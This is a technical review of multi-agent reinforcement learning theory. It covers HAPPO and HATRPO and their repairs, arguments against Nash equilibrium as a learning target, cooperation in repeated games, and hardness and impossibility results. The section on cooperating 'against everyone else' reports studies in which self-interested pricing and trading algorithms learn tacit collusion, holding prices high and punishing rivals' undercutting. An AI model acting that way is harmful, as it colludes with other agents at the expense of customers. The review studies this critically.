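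Zhong and colleagues also tested HAPPO without two features that the theory calls for, on a simulated walker with either two or six agents. Forcing the agents to share parameters led to worse final policies, especially with six agents. Updating the agents in a fixed order hurt the two-agent team throughout training, while the six-agent team learned faster at first but finished behind. They concluded that the algorithms' performance "relies strongly on the close connection between theory and implementation".

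### Where the guarantee slips

Later researchers looked for the points where HATRPO and HAPPO depart from the theory in practice, and tried to repair them.

Sharing a network among similar agents often speeds up learning, but it also creates a problem that Yu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Improving monotonic optimization in heterogeneous multi-agent reinforcement learning*, call policy baseline drift. Suppose agents 1 and 3 share a network and agent 2 has its own. When agent 1 updates, agent 3's policy also changes before its turn. The program then calculates agent 3's ratios against a policy that no longer matches the one that collected the data, so the reweighting is wrong. In StarCraft, HAPPO with shared networks learned quickly at first, but its win rate then swung widely and never became high. Saving copies of all the old policies before the first turn helped but didn't fully solve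 the problem.

Their remedy, OMDPG, drops the ratios. A critic estimates how much the team would lose if an agent did nothing while the agents after it chose their best actions. Yu, Lin and colleagues write that this keeps the improvement guarantee. However, the critic compares each action with doing nothing, whereas the lemma compares it with the agent's average behaviour, so the terms no longer cancel as the lemma requires. The case for OMDPG therefore depends on its experimental results, which were good, as the average win rates show.

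| Battle | OMDPG | MAPPO | HAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard mixed-unit map | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.45 |
| 8 units against 15 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| 11 units against 21 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| 16 units against 30 | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.15 |

HAPPO did worse than MAPPO on three of the four maps, even though the teams mixed different kinds of unit, which should have suited HAPPO. On the standard map, Zhong and colleagues had reported 89% for HAPPO after 20 million steps. Training length and settings may account for some of the difference.

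HATRPO also gives every agent the same KL limit. Shek, Shi and Tokekar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Trust Region Policy Optimisation*, argue that this wastes much of the permitted change on agents with little to gain. They built a two-agent game whose reward has a low peak near the starting point and a higher one further away. The agents stopped near the low peak under equal limits, but reached the higher one when one agent could use more of the same total.

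Shek and colleagues propose two ways of dividing the total KL divergence among agents. HATRPO-G repeatedly picks the agent with the most improvement per unit of KL divergence, lets it update, and subtracts the amount it used from the total. HATRPO-W divides the total according to each agent's expected gain, and some agents may get nothing. On simulated robots, with five runs per task, the final returns were 25.2% and 22.5% higher than HATRPO's. HATRPO-G's results varied more from run to run.

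The formula for HATRPO-W is puzzling because it measures an agent's expected gain by its average advantage under its current policy, which is always zero when the advantages are exact. Unless the program calculates something else, the method ranks agents by estimation error. Both methods also update agents in ranked order instead of random order. The improvement theorem allows any order, but the proof that the agents approach an equilibrium no longer applies, because it requires every agent to have a chance of going first.

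The third problem is the product of ratios. Even if clipping kept every agent's ratio between 0.8 and 1.2, the update for the last of 17 agents would multiply 16 of them, so one past experience could get a weight of 18 and another a weight of about 1/36. Le and Ta (2026), in *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates*, prove that the average weight can grow exponentially with the number of agents that have already updated. They also measured the variance of HAPPO's advantage estimates. For later agents, it reached about 10 times the first agent's variance on a six-agent walker, 100 times on an eight-agent ant, and more than a million times on the 17-agent humanoid.

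MAPPO avoids this problem by ignoring the partners' ratios, but this biases its objective. Le and Ta keep the product of the ratios but cap it at 1, so an agent may give an experience less weight than before but never more. The cap also introduces some bias, but the variance stays bounded however large the team is. For an ideal version of the capped method, they prove that after K rounds the joint policy is within ε of an equilibrium, where ε shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. Halving ε therefore takes about four times as many rounds. This guarantee is more useful than one about infinite training, though it still assumes exact advantages and doesn't specify how much data each round needs.

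In tests with at least three runs each, the capped HATRPO beat the original on all nine robot tasks and all three StarCraft maps. The capped HAPPO was the best method on two of those maps, and MAPPO was slightly better on the third. With half the usual number of parallel simulations, which made the estimates noisier, the capped HAPPO beat the original on five of six tasks.

Another limitation is that the proofs assume the agents randomise independently. While the two robots at the door are still exploring, each might go half the time, which earns 0.75 on average. A coordinator who tossed a coin to choose which robot goes would earn them 2 every time, and both would still get practice in each role. *HCPO* (Liu, Tu and colleagues, 2025) adds a "conductor" network that gives all the agents a common instruction, and proves monotonic improvement for the combined system. Over five runs per map,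 the method was the first to win at least 90% of battles on all five StarCraft maps used.

After training, however, each agent has its own copy of the conductor and receives no messages. Two copies can pick different instructions unless the choice is nearly certain. The proof of improvement applies only to the central conductor, but in the tests the local copies did about as well.

### Does the proof explain the gains?

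The strongest results come from comparing teams that differ in more than one way. In the football and humanoid tests, MAPPO's agents shared one policy, while HAPPO's had separate policies and updated them one at a time. A single network may be poorly suited to controlling 17 different body parts. That would explain MAPPO's failure on the humanoid without relying on any theorem about sequential updates, and it fits the result that sharing a policy also hurt HAPPO.

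A comparison in which both algorithms use separate policies is more informative. Zhong and colleagues ran one on three tasks with a pair of robot hands, and HAPPO did better than MAPPO on all three. This is the paper's best evidence for updating agents one at a time, but it comes from three runs per task, and the MAPPO results came from another team's earlier experiments. The ablations tested policy sharing and the order of updates. They didn't include the obvious third test of having the agents update at the same time with the rest of HAPPO unchanged.

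Le and Ta's experiments also contradicted some of the evidence that tied the results to the theory. Zhong and colleagues took HAPPO's smooth progress in the battle of 27 against 30 as a sign of monotonic improvement, but Le and Ta found HAPPO unstable on the same map. They also saw little difference between fixed and random orders, even on the six-agent walker where Zhong and colleagues had reported one. On the humanoid, where the variance was worst, capping the ratios barely changed the return. Le and Ta accept that noisy updates aren't always harmful and may sometimes help agents explore.

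The theorem also can't explain why some members of the family do better than others. HAA2C has no limit on its steps, yet it has the same guarantee as HAPPO. Zhong and colleagues found that HAA2C varied more between runs and had trouble matching the others on simple tasks with continuous actions. Kuba and colleagues' template thus has the same weakness they had criticized in the older trust-region theory, which couldn't explain why PPO with clipping did so much better than a version with a KL penalty.

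The theory still helped with designing algorithms, because researchers used the lemma to work out how each agent's update could account for its partners' latest changes. The resulting methods are often competitive and sometimes much better where agents have different bodies or roles. On the present evidence, separate policies probably explain much of that advantage, and updating in turn may explain some of it. The guarantee of monotonic improvement explains little, because the programs that achieved these results don't meet its conditions.

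## The case that convergence to equilibrium is the wrong target

Even if engineers could meet every condition of the theorem on sequential updates, it would guarantee only that their agents approach a Nash equilibrium, which can be a bad outcome. Some researchers who agree that the field needs theory therefore think it has been proving the wrong thing.

In *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006) objected that researchers kept devising learning rules and checking whether they converge to an equilibrium, without explaining why anyone should want convergence. The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published the paper in 2007 with replies from economists and computer scientists.

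### Five research aims

Shoham and colleagues found that work on learning agents mixes up five aims, each with its own test of success:

- To calculate something about a game, such as an equilibrium. Learning is then only a method of calculation, and convergence is the whole point.
- To describe how people, animals or organisations learn. A learning rule succeeds if it matches their behaviour.
- To find learning rules that are in equilibrium with each other, so that no agent gains by switching to a different rule.
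- To design a team of agents with a shared reward. What counts is the team's return and the cost of achieving it.
- To design one agent that earns a high reward among others with their own interests.

Shoham and colleagues see little use for equilibrium analysis in teams, because the agents run the program their designers gave them and can't deviate. For a single agent acting among others, they write that "convergence to an equilibrium is not a goal in and of itself". They give the following game as an example.

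| | Agent 2: left | Agent 2: right |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: up | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| Agent 1: down | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Agent 1 earns more from "down" whatever agent 2 does, and agent 2's best reply to "down" is "left", so in the only equilibrium they earn 2 and 1. But if agent 1 keeps playing "up", agent 2 will learn to play "right", and they will earn 3 and 2. In what Shoham and colleagues call teaching, agent 1 gives up some immediate reward to influence what agent 2 learns, which an agent that always moves towards its best reply would never do.

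Teaching a partner works only if the agent will meet it again. Fudenberg and Levine (2007), in *An economist's perspective on multi-agent learning*, point out that in a large population of strangers, an agent has little influence on its future partners and may as well maximise its immediate reward. They agree that there has been "a rush to equilibrium". But as economists, they mainly want to predict when people's behaviour will resemble an equilibrium, so convergence remains a central question for them.

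Stone (2007), in *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question*, thinks that even the five aims rely too heavily on game theory. In simulated robot football, each player decides what to do ten times a second with incomplete information, and the result may depend on 21 other players. Stone sees little hope of identifying any equilibrium in such a game, and his own agents learned how and where to pass without identifying one.

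A designer who gives up on equilibrium needs another definition of success. Young points out in another reply, *The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning*, that "earn a high reward" isn't precise enough, because the best achievable return depends on what the other agents do.

### Settling for the worse equilibrium

Suppose two agents both receive a reward of 10 if they both choose A, 1 if they both choose B, and 0 if they choose differently. Both matching outcomes are equilibria. An agent does better with A whenever its partner chooses A with a probability above 1/11, so agents that start out choosing at random will usually settle on A. But if they have already settled on B, perhaps because its reward used to be higher, an agent that tries A alone gets 0 instead of 1. The agents can therefore stay at the worse equilibrium, and this would count as success if convergence were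 the only goal.

Penalties for failed coordination make the trap much harder to avoid. In *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, Claus and Boutilier (1998) demonstrated this with the climbing game, in which both agents receive the reward in the cell they reach.

| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 1: B | −30 | 7 | 0 |
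| Agent 1: C | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The best outcome is 11, but agents that begin by choosing at random learn to avoid it. With a random partner, agent 1 gets an average of −6.3 from A, −7.7 from B and 3.7 from C. Agent 2 also does best with C, so they both choose C and get 5. Agent 2 then switches to B, which gives 6 when agent 1 chooses C. Agent 1 then switches to B too, because that raises the score to 7. Neither agent can now gain by changing alone, and an agent that tried A would lower the team's score by 37 points.

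Claus and Boutilier observed this path in experiments with agents that used Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a running estimate of the value of each action. They also argue that such agents almost surely reach an equilibrium if they reduce their exploration in the right way. Along this path, the reward improves monotonically, from 5 to 6 to 7, and the agents converge to an equilibrium, but the team gets 4 points less than it could.

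Knowing the rewards doesn't solve the problem. Claus and Boutilier also tested agents that learned the value of every joint action, but these did little better, because each still chose its best reply to its partner's past actions. Choosing more optimistically helped. In a similar game with two equally good equilibria and a safe but poor one, each agent valued an action by the best reward it could bring, weighted by how likely the partner was to make the matching choice. In preliminary tests, these agents reached one of the good equilibria every time. Without the weighting they did badly, because they failed to coordinate on the same good equilibrium.

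Later researchers made choosing among equilibria an explicit goal. *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the climbing game to test whether a method finds the best equilibrium. Someone who wants convergence proofs can accept this goal too, because when agents share a reward, the best joint policy is always an equilibrium. The objection is therefore that the usual theorem guarantees convergence to some equilibrium but not to the best one.

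### When the only equilibrium is the bad outcome

A one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma has only one equilibrium, mutual defection, so there is no better equilibrium to choose. In the version used earlier, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1.5 and a lone cooperator loses 0.5. Proving that agents converge to equilibrium in this game therefore proves that they each end up with 0.

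Cooperation can last if the players meet repeatedly and care enough about the future. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever. With a discount factor γ, a player that always cooperates earns

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

A player that defects gets 1.5 immediately and 0 from then on. Cooperating is at least as good when 1/(1 − γ) ≥ 1.5, which means γ ≥ 1/3, the same threshold as for tit-for-tat. If γ is the chance of another round, a one-in-three chance is enough.

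For other payoffs, let R be the reward for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and T for defecting alone. The condition is then

R/(1 − γ) ≥ T + γP/(1 − γ), or γ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

Players therefore need more patience when the temptation to defect, T − R, is larger.

But permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium of the repeated game. Young cites the Folk Theorem, the result that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any combination of average payoffs in equilibrium, as long as each gets at least what it could secure alone. So learners that are proven to reach some equilibrium of the repeated game could still get 1 each, 0 each or something in between.

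No-regret learning, a popular alternative to equilibrium, also fails here. An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned by always playing one fixed action, assuming its opponents had made the same moves. Many algorithms provably reduce average regret to zero. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns 0.5 more against every move, so an agent that keeps cooperating always has regret. Shoham and colleagues point out that the no-regret criterion therefore requires defection. The regret calculation assumes that the partner would have kept cooperating with a defector.

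*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) works out when self-interested learners can sustain cooperation. In its basic game, a player can pay a cost c to give its partner a benefit b. The Prisoner's Dilemma above is the case where c is 0.5 and b is 1.5. Permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation if γ > c/b (again 1/3 here), but this strategy was fragile for patient agents that rarely explored.

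Simulated agents more reliably learned a forgiving rule called win-stay, lose-shift, under which a player cooperates if both players made the same choice in the last round and defects otherwise. A player that defects once gets b, then 0 in the next round, and then cooperation resumes. Cooperating in both rounds would have earned it (b − c) + γ(b − c), so cooperation is better when γ > c/(b − c), or 1/2 with these payoffs. This threshold is higher because the punishment lasts only one round.

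Tit-for-tat doesn't last among these learners, although it rewards cooperation. Against a tit-for-tat partner, a sufficiently patient learner does better by always cooperating, even after the partner has defected, because retaliation starts a cycle of revenge. Once the learner stops retaliating, its partner has no reason to keep cooperating.

Geng and colleagues also studied reputation. If an agent sees a stranger's reputation with probability q, cooperation can be stable when γq > c/b. With the same payoffs and q = 1/2, γ must exceed 2/3. Agents also escaped mutual defection faster when they updated on smaller batches of experience, which made their updates noisier, although noisy updates are a drawback when agents share a reward.

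These conditions show when cooperation can last once agents reach it, but not that every group will reach it. Cooperation can also be a mistake. In the one-shot game, agents that start with optimistic estimates can keep cooperating because they explore too little to learn that defection has a higher payoff. With the payoffs above, this can happen if they choose at random less than about 42% of the time. An experimenter who sees cooperation should therefore check whether it continues when the agents explore more.

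### When the agents cooperate against everyone else

Cooperation that benefits the agents can hurt other people. Suppose two shops buy an item for 1 and each week charge either 4 or 5 for it. Ten customers buy from the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices match. Each shop earns 15 a week if both charge 4 and 20 if both charge 5. If only one charges 4, it gets all the customers and earns 30. This is another Prisoner's Dilemma, but the customers are better off when the shops "defect" by charging 4.

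If the shops compete every week, the threat of a price war can keep both prices at 5. A shop that undercuts the other gains 10 once and then loses 5 in each week of the war. With a discount factor of 0.95, a two-week war costs it about 9.3 and a three-week war about 13.5, so three weeks are enough to deter undercutting. The ten customers together pay 10 more each week than they would if both shops charged 4.

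Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether algorithms could learn to do this by themselves. They simulated sellers that set prices by Q-learning in a standard economic model of repeated price competition. The sellers couldn't communicate, and each pursued only its own profit. According to the working-paper version, each seller had a constant cost per item, and demand followed a logit formula, so customers shifted gradually towards a cheaper seller instead of all leaving at once.

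The sellers consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. They also learned to temporarily punish price cuts and then gradually return to high prices, as in the three-week price war. Calvano and colleagues found the same behavior when they varied the number of sellers, gave them different costs or demand, and added various forms of uncertainty.

The punishments are important evidence because high prices alone could come from too little exploration, like the mistaken cooperation that Geng and colleagues describe. In that case, a seller that explored more would discover that undercutting is profitable, and prices would fall. But if rivals punish price cuts, a seller that explores more will only confirm that undercutting lowers its profits.

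*Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, a follow-up by Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues, put the algorithms in a market where a low price could result from either a rival's cheating or weak demand. The algorithms still learned to collude if they had enough time, but they sometimes started price wars when no one had cheated, because they couldn't tell the two causes apart. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studied the same subject in financial markets, where the learners are traders.

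Critics doubt that these simulations show a realistic danger. *Artificial Collusion*, published in *Management Science*, reports that Q-learning reaches collusive equilibria only on timescales irrelevant to a firm's goals. The simulations also commit competitors to the same algorithm, while a real firm could switch to another.

These are good reasons not to infer from the simulations that shops' software is colluding now. A firm could first train its algorithm in a simulator, where training runs faster, but it would have to guess how its rivals' software behaves. Language-model agents that set prices don't need this long training and raise separate questions. The criticism doesn't affect the objection to equilibrium as a target, because learners that converge to a collusive equilibrium satisfy a convergence theorem but leave customers paying higher prices.

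### Learning that takes the other learner into account

If the default outcome is bad, designers can build agents that try to change it. One approach is opponent shaping, in which an agent accounts for how its behaviour will affect what the other agent learns. The best-known method is learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018.

Ordinary policy gradient agents treat their partners' policies as fixed, but a LOLA agent accounts for its partner's next gradient step. It adds a correction to its own gradient equal to the effect of its policy on the partner's step, multiplied by the effect of that step on its own return.

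Matching pennies shows what the correction does. As before, let a₁ and a₂ be how far each player's probability of heads is above one half, with player 1 trying to raise their product and player 2 trying to lower it. Player 1's ordinary slope is a₂. Player 2's next step will be −ηa₁, so raising a₁ by one unit lowers that step by η, and each unit of player 2's movement is worth a₁ to player 1. The correction is therefore −ηa₁. By the same reasoning for player 2, the updates are

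a₁′ = a₁ + η(a₂ − ηa₁) and a₂′ = a₂ − η(a₁ + ηa₂).

Each update now multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 − η² + η⁴ instead of 1 + η². The new factor is below 1 for any η between 0 and 1, so the players spiral inwards. With η at 0.1, the distance halves in about 140 updates.

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the correction can favour cooperation. An agent that cooperates only with cooperators gives its partner a reason to learn to cooperate, and a LOLA agent accounts for this benefit. In Foerster and colleagues' experiments, two LOLA agents learned to play much like tit-for-tat, while ordinary learners learned to defect. However, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) note in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* that opponent-shaping methods such as LOLA require access to the opponents' parameters, which a competitor is unlikely to share.

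*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement. Its agent observes its partner's actions and learns to predict how the partner will respond to each of its own. It estimates the partner's reward with its own value function, swapping the two roles. A cooperative policy adds this estimate to the agent's own value, and a hostile policy subtracts it. The agent switches between the two policies depending on how the partner behaves.

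In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, an agent that gives both values equal weight values cooperating with a cooperator at 1 + 1 = 2 and defecting against one at 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. Morri and colleagues report that one such agent can lead a standard learner to cooperate when it would otherwise have defected. This is teaching in Shoham and colleagues' sense. So far the method works only for two players whose situations are similar enough for swapping roles to make sense.

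Altmann and colleagues instead change the rewards with a method called DRIVE. An agent whose latest result was at least as good as it expected sends its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour sends back the difference between its own average reward and the one it received, and both agents adjust their rewards by that amount. If a defector gets 1.5 and its victim has been averaging −0.5, the difference is −2, so the defector ends up with −0.5 and the victim with 1.5. Cooperating then gives a higher reward than defecting whatever the other agent does, with 1 instead of −0.5 against a cooperator and 1.5 instead of 0 against a defector.

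The swap works for any Prisoner's Dilemma, so nobody has to retune the method when the rewards change. Altmann and colleagues state that their proof is about incentives, not convergence, so it is an example of theory aimed at a different target. But the agents have to report their rewards honestly and accept deductions. A selfish owner would prefer an agent that did neither, so someone would have to enforce the scheme.

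### Is equilibrium at least a minimum requirement?

In *AWESOME*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2006) accept that convergence to an equilibrium may not be enough but argue that a satisfactory algorithm should at least achieve it. At a minimum, they require that an agent learn the best reply to opponents whose policies stay fixed, and that agents who all use the algorithm converge to a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game.

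They insist on the one-shot game partly because a designer may not know how much the agents value the future. If the agents don't value it at all, cooperation based on later rewards collapses. The game may also be repeated only for training, as when a robot football team plays thousands of practice matches, and threats about future matches then make little sense. They also prefer Nash equilibrium to weaker concepts that need a shared signal, because the agents may not have one.

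Conitzer and Sandholm's algorithm computes an equilibrium in advance. It looks for a best reply while the other agents' behaviour seems stable, and returns to the equilibrium when that behaviour seems to change. In the climbing game, a designer could have it compute the equilibrium worth 11, although Conitzer and Sandholm warn that the agents may still converge to another one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it can only lead the agents to defect.

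A simple argument for equilibrium is that stability requires it. If a joint policy isn't an equilibrium, at least one agent can gain by changing, and an agent that keeps learning may well discover how. Cooperation lasts in the repeated games because no player gains by abandoning it. Patient players cooperate because they would lose more later by defecting than they would gain now, and the shops keep prices high because undercutting would start a price war. Geng and colleagues also relied on equilibrium analysis, deriving their conditions for cooperation by checking that no agent gains from a different action.

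But this argument supports equilibria of the game the agents are actually playing. When agents expect to meet again, requiring convergence to the one-shot equilibrium would rule out cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Stability also matters less when one owner controls all the agents and stops their training before use, because none of them can change its policy after that. And a group that never settles can still do well. In one of Geng and colleagues' simulations, agents that learned to choose among whole strategies kept cycling between three of them, while their rate of cooperation stayed close to 100%.

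Shoham and colleagues recommend guarantees about rewards instead of convergence to equilibrium. They require an agent in a two-player repeated game to earn nearly the best possible reward against a chosen class of opponents and a good reward against copies of itself. Against any other opponent, it must earn at least roughly what it could guarantee itself however that opponent played. They proved that one algorithm meets all three requirements when the chosen opponents have fixed policies, and later extended the results to opponents that react to recent moves.

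These guarantees avoid some of the problems with equilibrium, but they protect only the agents. Two pricing algorithms could meet all three requirements while keeping their prices at 5. To protect the customers, a designer would have to include their interests in the guarantee.

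## What can and cannot be proved about learning agents

Shoham and colleagues proved their reward guarantees for two-player repeated games. Deployed systems often have more than two agents and many states, which the agents can observe only partly. Theorists have shown that no possible learning method can offer some guarantees in games with these features. They have also proved positive results, often for slightly different versions of the problem.

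### Nash equilibria can be out of reach

John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many agents and actions has an equilibrium, provided the agents may randomise. The proof gives no fast way to find one. In *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, which first appeared in 2006, Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou showed that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007) proves the same for games with only two players.

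PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution must exist but may be hard to find. In the standard example, 2ⁿ points are joined by arrows, with at most one arrow into each point and at most one out. One known point has an arrow out but none in. The path that starts there can't loop back on itself, so it has to end, and the task is to find an endpoint. Following the arrows can take about 2ⁿ steps. With n = 100 and a billion steps a second, that is about 40 trillion years. Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, which means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in PPAD.

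The proof relies on fixed points. Brouwer's theorem states that any continuous map from a solid cube to itself leaves at least one point where it was. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain that finding a Nash equilibrium is no harder than finding such a point and, less obviously, no easier. To show the latter, theorists write the map as a circuit of simple arithmetic gates and build a game in which agents represent the wires. The probability that an agent picks a certain action represents the number on its wire, and the rewards are set so that the agent can gain by changing its strategy whenever that number is wrong. In a small example from the notes, the gates are all satisfied only when every wire carries 1/2, much as the only equilibrium of matching pennies is to show heads half the time.

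This limits learning too, because a computer can simulate the agents' training. Unless every PPAD problem can be solved in polynomial time, no training method reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game in time polynomial in the size of the reward table. Nobody has proved that PPAD problems are hard, and a proof would also show that P and NP differ. The best evidence comes from cryptography. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (2026) cites several papers that derive the hardness of PPAD from assumptions that cryptographers already rely on.

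Even an ε-Nash equilibrium can still be impractical to compute. For two agents with N actions each, a 2003 algorithm by Lipton, Markakis and Mehta takes time N^O(log N/ε²). Each agent only needs to mix over roughly log N/ε² actions, so the algorithm tries all such mixtures. With 1,000 actions and ε = 0.1, that is about 690 actions even without the hidden constant, and 1,000⁶⁹⁰ combinations are far too many to try.

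*Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (Rubinstein, 2016) showed that the log N in the exponent is close to the best possible for a small fixed ε. *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (Golowich, 2026) showed the same for the 1/ε² factor when ε shrinks as the game grows. Earlier lower bounds had only 1/ε in its place. Both results need an extra assumption.

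Rubinstein also proved unconditionally that in some games with n agents, finding even an approximate Nash equilibrium takes 2^Ω(n) queries, where each query reveals the rewards of one joint action. This limit bears more directly on reinforcement learning because agents that learn by trial and error get this information only by playing. The number of trials they need can therefore grow exponentially with the number of agents, whatever the learning rule. The bound holds even if a small fraction of the agents are allowed to play far from their best reply.

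### Recommendations that depend only on the state

In a one-step game, a coarse correlated equilibrium is easier to find, because the standard technique of linear programming computes one quickly. Finding one becomes hard again in Markov games if the recommendations must be stationary, meaning that they depend only on the current state and not on the step or the history. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, proved that finding even an approximate stationary equilibrium of this kind is PPAD-hard with only two agents and a fixed discount factor.

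The proof uses games in which the agents take turns, so only one agent's action matters in each state. A shared recommendation then has no simultaneous actions to coordinate, and any coarse correlated equilibrium yields a Nash equilibrium. This allows the states to serve as gates in a circuit.

The difficulty does not depend on the agents taking turns. In *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games*, Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026) proved the same hardness when one agent alone decides which state comes next, as long as both agents affect the rewards. In these games, a coarse correlated equilibrium need not yield a Nash equilibrium. If the agent that controls the states does not affect the rewards, the problem becomes easy.

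Both papers distinguish a strict version, where no agent gains by opting out from any state, from a looser one that averages over starting states. The hardness result for the looser version with a fixed error depended on a conjecture called PCP for PPAD. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) describes this conjecture as the hardness of satisfying all but a small fraction of a circuit's gates. OpenAI proved it in September 2026, in a paper that *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (2026) cites. The hardness of both versions is now as well supported as the hardness of Nash equilibria.

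An engineer can avoid this limit by letting the agents' policies depend on the time step. If the game has a last step, a program can solve that step first and then work backward to the start. Daskalakis and colleagues cut a discounted game off after log(1/ε)/(1 − γ) steps, which is about 460 for γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01. They also designed an algorithm that learns time-dependent policies from experience, using an amount of data that grows linearly with the number of agents. In the single-controller games, a shared random number drawn at the start also works, because it lets the agents choose among whole joint policies.

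Hidden information makes the recommendations harder to compute. According to *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* (2026), finding an exact correlated equilibrium in a game with many moves is in the complexity class PPAD, but becomes PPAD-hard if the recommendations may mix only a limited number of joint plans.

### Teammates that see different things

Planning for a team that shares a reward and sees the full state is a single-agent problem, but planning becomes much harder when each agent sees only part of the state. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2002), Bernstein, Givan and colleagues proved that finding the best joint policy over a limited number of steps is NEXP-complete, even for two agents. NEXP is the class of problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check.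 Some problems in NEXP provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, and a NEXP-complete problem is at least as hard as any of them, so this one has no polynomial-time algorithm either, regardless of any unproved conjecture.

The number of policies gives some idea of the difficulty. Suppose each of two agents has two actions and receives one of two observations after each step. Over five steps, an agent may face 31 histories of observations, and its policy must specify an action for each. There are therefore 2³¹ policies per agent and about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ pairs of policies.

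The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a team game. The puzzle is to cover a floor of 2ⁿ by 2ⁿ squares with tiles, under rules about which tiles may lie side by side. In the game, each of two agents learns the position of one square and names a tile for it. If they get the same square, they must name the same tile, and if their squares are neighbours, the tiles must obey the rules. Neither agent knows which square the other has, so a team that never loses must have a valid plan for the entire floor. Checking whether a perfect joint policy exists therefore amounts to solving the puzzle.

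Theorists can still rewrite the team's problem as a single-agent one, whose states are probability distributions over everything that may have happened so far. Garrido-Merchán (2026) stresses in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that this reduction is exact but requires knowing how the environment works, so it helps with planning more than with learning. Solving the reduced problem also still takes an enormous amount of computation. A radio link that lets the robots share what they see may help more than a better algorithm, since unrestricted communication removes the source of the difficulty.

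### Learning rules that can't always settle

Other results limit learning even for agents with unlimited computing power. In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2003), Hart and Mas-Colell studied uncoupled rules, in which each agent adjusts to what the others do without using the others' rewards. Ordinary independent policy gradient is uncoupled, but LOLA is not, because it uses the partner's rewards to predict the partner's next step. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no smooth uncoupled rule based only on the current policies converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game, even when only games with exactly one equilibrium are considered.

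Matching pennies helps explain the proof. At the equilibrium, player 1 is indifferent between heads and tails, and player 2's rewards determine how often player 1 must show heads. Changing those rewards moves the equilibrium to a different probability for player 1, but player 1 cannot detect the change. Player 1's rule must therefore leave its policy unchanged at all of these probabilities. But then player 1 never corrects deviations in its own policy, and the same is true of player 2. Without some such correction, an equilibrium cannot reliably attract nearby policies.

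Learning rules with memory and randomness can avoid this theorem. For instance, agents can keep their policies while they are satisfied and try random new ones when they aren't, until all of them happen to be satisfied at once. This may take an extremely long time. Hart and Mansour proved in *How Long to Equilibrium?* (2010) that when agents each know only their own rewards, the information they must exchange to reach a Nash equilibrium may grow exponentially with the number of agents, but only polynomially to reach a correlated equilibrium.

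Using everyone's rewards doesn't guarantee convergence either. *An Impossibility Theorem in Game Dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) proves that in some games, every continuous rule that maps the current joint policy to the next one has starting points from which play never ends up at a Nash equilibrium. One example is a game whose equilibria form a closed loop. A rule that drew every joint policy to the loop would have to shrink a solid region onto a ring without tearing it, which is topologically impossible.

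Games with a loop of equilibria are rare, and a small change to the rewards can break the loop. But Milionis and colleagues also proved a version for approximate equilibria that covers a set of games with positive measure, so a randomly chosen game has some chance of belonging to it. The theorem does not apply to Conitzer and Sandholm's AWESOME algorithm, because its agents compute an equilibrium in advance and remember past play. Finding that equilibrium adds to the computation the agents must do.

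### What October 2026 changed

Some of the sharpest results about games relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a conjecture about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three variables. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. Under ETH, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some constant c above zero. OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the conjecture in October 2026. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains that OpenAI's algorithm takes 2^O(n log log n/√log n) steps, and that the exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n as n grows.

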